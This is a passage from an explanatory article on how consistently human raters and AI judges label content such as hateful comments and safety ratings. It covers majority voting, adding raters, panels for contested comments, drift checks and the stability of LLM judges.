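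The model fails because it treats every comment as equally difficult. At the opposite extreme, raters could label about half of the comments at random and label the rest the same way every time. Each rater would again change their label on about 25% of comments, but the majority label would also change on about 25%, however many people voted. The real comments seem to lie between these extremes. If the comment about the flats splits the raters 12 to 10, only two of them have to change their minds to reverse the result.

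Some of the majority flips could also come from drift that the raters shared. Voting doesn't average out shared drift, and it magnifies the effect on borderline comments. If everyone's chance of calling a comment harmful falls from 60% to 40%, the chance that the majority calls it harmful falls from 68% to 32% with five raters, and from 83% to 17% with 21. Voting protects the label on clear comments. If everyone's chance falls from 95% to 85%, the majority of five still calls the comment harmful 97% of the time.

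The 88.4% also comes from the same 22 people voting twice. People with firm views vote the same way both times, but a new panel might include more people from one side. The 22 raters' majority matched the dataset's original labels, which came from other annotators, on only 71.7% of comments (kappa 0.44). *STABLEVAL* (2026), which treats the same problem in tests of AI systems, argues that choosing a different subset of the raters can change how the systems rank if even one item's majority depends on a single vote and the systems' scores are close enough.

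### More people or more answers

A project could ask one rater for several answers instead of recruiting more people. The hate speech retest gives a rough idea of how much this would help in estimating the share of people who would call a comment hateful. A single label misses that share by about 42 percentage points on average (root-mean-square error). Five answers from the same rater would reduce the error to about 28 points, and one answer from each of five raters would reduce it to about 19.

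The calculation splits the error into variance from a rater's own wavering (0.1275, half the flip rate) and variance from differences between raters (0.0515, half the gap between self-agreement and agreement between people). Repeated answers from the same rater reduce only the wavering, whereas new raters reduce both. The estimate assumes that raters don't remember their earlier answers, so repeats would probably help even less in practice. Repeated answers make the most sense when a project has only one qualified expert.

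For average scores, a standard formula predicts the benefit of adding raters. If one rating has reliability *r*, the average of *k* ratings has reliability:

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much averaging more ratings improves reliability, meaning how closely one panel's averages would reproduce another's. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested it on ratings of how similar two words are. Reliability rose from 0.574 for single ratings to 0.940 for averages of 13, close to the prediction. If single ratings of harm had a reliability of 0.3, averaging five would raise it to 0.68, and it would take ten to pass 0.8. Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent formula for majority votes.

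Averages are also more stable than majority labels. When a vote changes from 12–10 to 10–12, the label reverses, but the share of raters who find the comment harmful only falls from 55% to 45%. A project can store that share as a probability and train a classifier on it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) shows the same effect in an automated judge that checked answers against marking criteria. About 3% of its verdicts on chemistry answers changed at least once over five runs, even though the probabilities hardly moved. These changes occurred only on items where its average probability was within 0.1 of an even split.

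Probabilities are easy to store, but estimating them takes many raters. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), about a quarter of conversations with AI systems got 15 to 25 votes for "safe" and 15 to 25 for "unsafe". When opinion on a conversation is evenly split, three raters will still all agree a quarter of the time, making the conversation look clear. The project also included a retest, which is rare for AI safety labels. Nineteen raters judged some of the same conversations in both phases, and the researchers counted how often each rater contradicted their earlier answers.

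Keeping every label is not always practical. Several people told Harvey and colleagues that they considered some of their items genuinely ambiguous but that they still needed one label for each.

Researchers disagree about whether to spend a fixed budget on more raters or more items. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) finds that comparisons between two AI models can be more reproducible with fewer items and as many as 100 ratings for each. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) finds that rankings are more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings on half as many documents. These results don't strictly conflict, because the second paper compares only one and two ratings per document.

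One person usually labels many items, so a lenient rater affects all of them, and the number of raters needed also depends on whether the analysis accounts for this. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) does so, the best number rises from 9 to 20 for a toxicity dataset and from 40 to 100 for DICES, a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations.

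If a developer needs only an overall score for a chatbot, it makes sense to start by labelling more items, because random label flips on different items largely cancel out. But when labels are used to decide which posts to remove, labelling other posts doesn't make the label on a doubtful post more reliable.

### Sending some comments to a panel

Extra raters are wasted on comments that everyone would label the same way. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could find the comments that need a second opinion. Its system is for volunteer Reddit moderators, who usually decide cases alone. In two earlier studies, pairs of moderators who reviewed the same comments disagreed on 13% and 23% of them.

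The model predicts how each moderator would vote on a comment. If a comment goes to a panel, a second moderator votes, and a third votes only if the first two disagree. Koshy and colleagues simulated this process on a dataset where five people had rated each comment for toxicity, and checked how often the final decision matched the majority of the five.

Sending just over 30% of comments to a panel worked almost as well as sending all of them. This would take at most about 1.6 votes per comment on average, compared with at least two if every comment went to a panel. The saving was smaller when crowd workers applied a real Reddit rule against rudeness and hostility, because about 60% of comments had to go to a panel to get nearly the full benefit.

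The best method chose comments on which the first decision differed from the model's predicted majority. Choosing the comments predicted to be most contested didn't seem to improve consistency. When opinion is almost evenly split, extra votes are nearly as likely to move the decision away from the majority as towards it. Panels are therefore good at correcting an unusual decision on a fairly clear comment, but they can't settle a contested one.

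The simulations didn't test whether a panel would decide the same way a month later. Panels can also be slow. One of the eight moderators Koshy and colleagues interviewed said a decision that took three days would come too late to matter. Another suggested using panels for appeals, so that a moderator could still act immediately. Delay matters less for a project that is only building a dataset.

### Keeping the same standard over time

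Hidden repeats are a cheap way to monitor flips. Repeating 5% of comments at random raises labelling costs by about 5%. A rater who labels 4,000 comments would provide 200 repeats, enough to estimate her flip rate reasonably well.

A project should spread anchor items over its whole length to detect slow drift and correct for changes in severity. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, used anchors to compare old and new versions of AI judges that score research proposals. They recommend collecting about 200 anchor scores before switching to a new version. If the new version is only stricter or more lenient, a project can adjust the scores. If the new version ranks the proposals differently, the project has to rescore them. The project shouldn't use a new version that gives almost everything the same score, as one did for 93% of proposals.

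A project could check human raters in a similar way, but the anchors should resemble the raters' usual work. One of Zhang and Yang's judges became stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors, some of which the researchers had chosen for being clearly sound or clearly flawed. On ordinary proposals, the judge became stricter by only 0.11 standard deviations, a change small enough to be due to chance.

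A project that compares two versions of a chatbot can mix responses from both in the same sessions and hide which version wrote each one. In the earlier example, raters would judge some of the old version's responses again in June, alongside the new ones. If the raters had become more lenient, both versions would benefit about equally. The project has to pay for the extra labels, and should preferably give the old responses to raters who haven't seen them, since seeing a response again may make it seem less offensive.

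Comparative ratings avoid the threshold. To rank comments by harm with best–worst scaling, raters pick the most and least harmful comments in each small set, and the project combines their choices. Kiritchenko and Mohammad found this method more reliable than rating scales for judging how positive or negative words and phrases are.

AI reviewers' rankings can hold fairly steady even when their thresholds shift. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus review the same 57 conference submissions. The percentiles the two versions gave the papers correlated at 0.73, but the shares they rated as worth accepting differed by 44 percentage points.

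A ranking doesn't show where harm begins, so somebody still has to choose a cut-off. Close comparisons can be unstable too, as they were in the kidney study.

### Dropping inconsistent raters

Removing the least consistent raters is easy, but it helps only if they are the cause of the inconsistency. Harvey and colleagues distinguish raters who don't follow the instructions from unclear instructions, items with too little information, and questions that depend on personal values. Retraining or removing raters can fix the first problem. Unclear instructions need rewriting, and an item with too little information needs more context or should be left out. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers treated all labels with low agreement as mistakes and refused to pay many of the raters. This was unfair to the raters and wouldn't have made ambiguous items clearer.

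Chance also makes some ordinary raters look unreliable. If everyone's true flip rate is 20% and each person relabels 50 comments, about 6% of raters will flip on at least 30% of theirs. A project that dropped everyone who reached that level would lose some raters who were no worse than the rest. It would also tend to penalise anyone who got harder comments.

Filtering out inconsistent annotators can also remove a viewpoint. Members of a group that a comment mentions may know that a word can be an insult or a joke among friends, and change their label depending on which meaning comes to mind. Without them, the labels would be more stable but would mostly reflect the views of people who know only one meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering changed 18.6% of majority labels, though this probably overstates the effect.

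Dropping a rater is easier to justify if they repeatedly get clear examples wrong, or if they are very inconsistent and have labelled a large part of the data, as happened with the Spanish posts in the sentiment project. Even then, a project can keep the excluded labels in a separate file and report its results with and without them, so that other researchers can see whether the exclusions changed the conclusions.

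### Whether AI judges are more stable

A language model used in place of inconsistent people doesn't get tired or upset, but it can still give different answers to the same question, partly because models usually choose their words with some randomness. Developers can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At zero, the model always picks the word it calculates to be most likely.

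Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models choose the better of two answers to 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on that question. Two runs would disagree more often, on roughly one question in five, because either could differ from the most common verdict. The paired answers were deliberately close in quality. They also appeared in random order, so some verdicts may have changed because the answers switched positions.

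Setting the temperature to zero reduced the rate to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other. Voting across runs also helped. At the normal temperature, it took 11 runs on average for the majority to match the majority of all 50 runs 95% of the time. But voting had the same limit as it does with people, since even 50 runs were too few for the less stable half of the questions.

A larger test found many random flips even at temperature zero. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts. When Yorke repeated the test unchanged, 21.2% of the outcomes changed, but the overall score moved by only about one point. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, which shows no sign of drift (McNemar statistic 0.47). Close calls changed most often, with different outcomes on 43.4%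 of prompts where GPT-4.1 had found the answers equal, but on only about 5% of those where it had clearly preferred one.

Yorke made the judge more repeatable by instructing it to give a verdict without explaining its reasoning. Only 5.6% of outcomes then changed on a rerun. However, the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, so the greater repeatability doesn't mean the judge had become better at telling good answers from bad ones.

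Turning off the randomness may not make a judge more accurate either. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three models judge whether summaries were consistent with the original articles. The table shows the models' accuracy against human labels, averaged so that consistent and inconsistent summaries count equally.

| Judge | Single run | Majority of three runs | Randomness turned off |
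| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller version) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

For all three judges, taking the majority answer from three runs was slightly more accurate than using a single run. Turning off the randomness did not improve accuracy, because it makes a judge repeat its mistakes as well as its correct answers.

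A model can give nearly identical scores each time and still agree poorly with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small models scored 300 responses three times each, on a scale from 0 to 100. One gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of responses, and the other for 92.3%. Yet their scores correlated at only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average scores of nine people. The people agreed closely with each other (average correlation 0.967), so inconsistent human ratings can't explain the result. Both models are old and much weaker than current ones, but any judge could have the same problem.

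AI judges of safety can give consistent verdicts and still be swayed by irrelevant wording. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) had 11 models judge which of two responses was safer. At temperature zero, eight models changed almost none of their verdicts on a rerun, and the other three changed 3.1% to 5.7%. But when an apology was added to the start of a response and the rest was left unchanged, one model nearly always preferred the version with the apology. Using a panel of different models reduced such errors but did not eliminate them.

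*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) measured whether LLM judges gave the same verdict when a response appeared in different languages. On responses about regulated advice and automated decisions, GPT-4o mini was perfectly consistent about safety because it gave every response the same verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged most of the English versions unsafe. Agreement across languages therefore doesn't show that a judge can recognise unsafe advice.

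AI judges' ratings can also change abruptly when a developer releases a new version. On 183 randomly chosen conference submissions, Guo found that the share rated worth accepting was 52 percentage points lower with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 4.6. No paper moved from rejection to acceptance. Two versions of Google's Gemini showed a similar fall. When Guo reran the same versions on a sample of 24 papers, no more than five switched between acceptance and rejection.

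An AI judge could change without getting a new version name. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) checked for this by having AI judges rescore the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of data collection. It found no hidden drift, although a test with 12 essays could easily miss a small change. Partway through, one judge's provider withdrew access to it.

Clearer instructions may not make two versions of a model apply the same standard. Guo told both versions of Opus that about 30% of submissions are successful and asked them to rate the papers accordingly, but their acceptance rates still differed by 79 percentage points. A project that has to change judges partway through should have the new version rescore some of the old items before comparing results.
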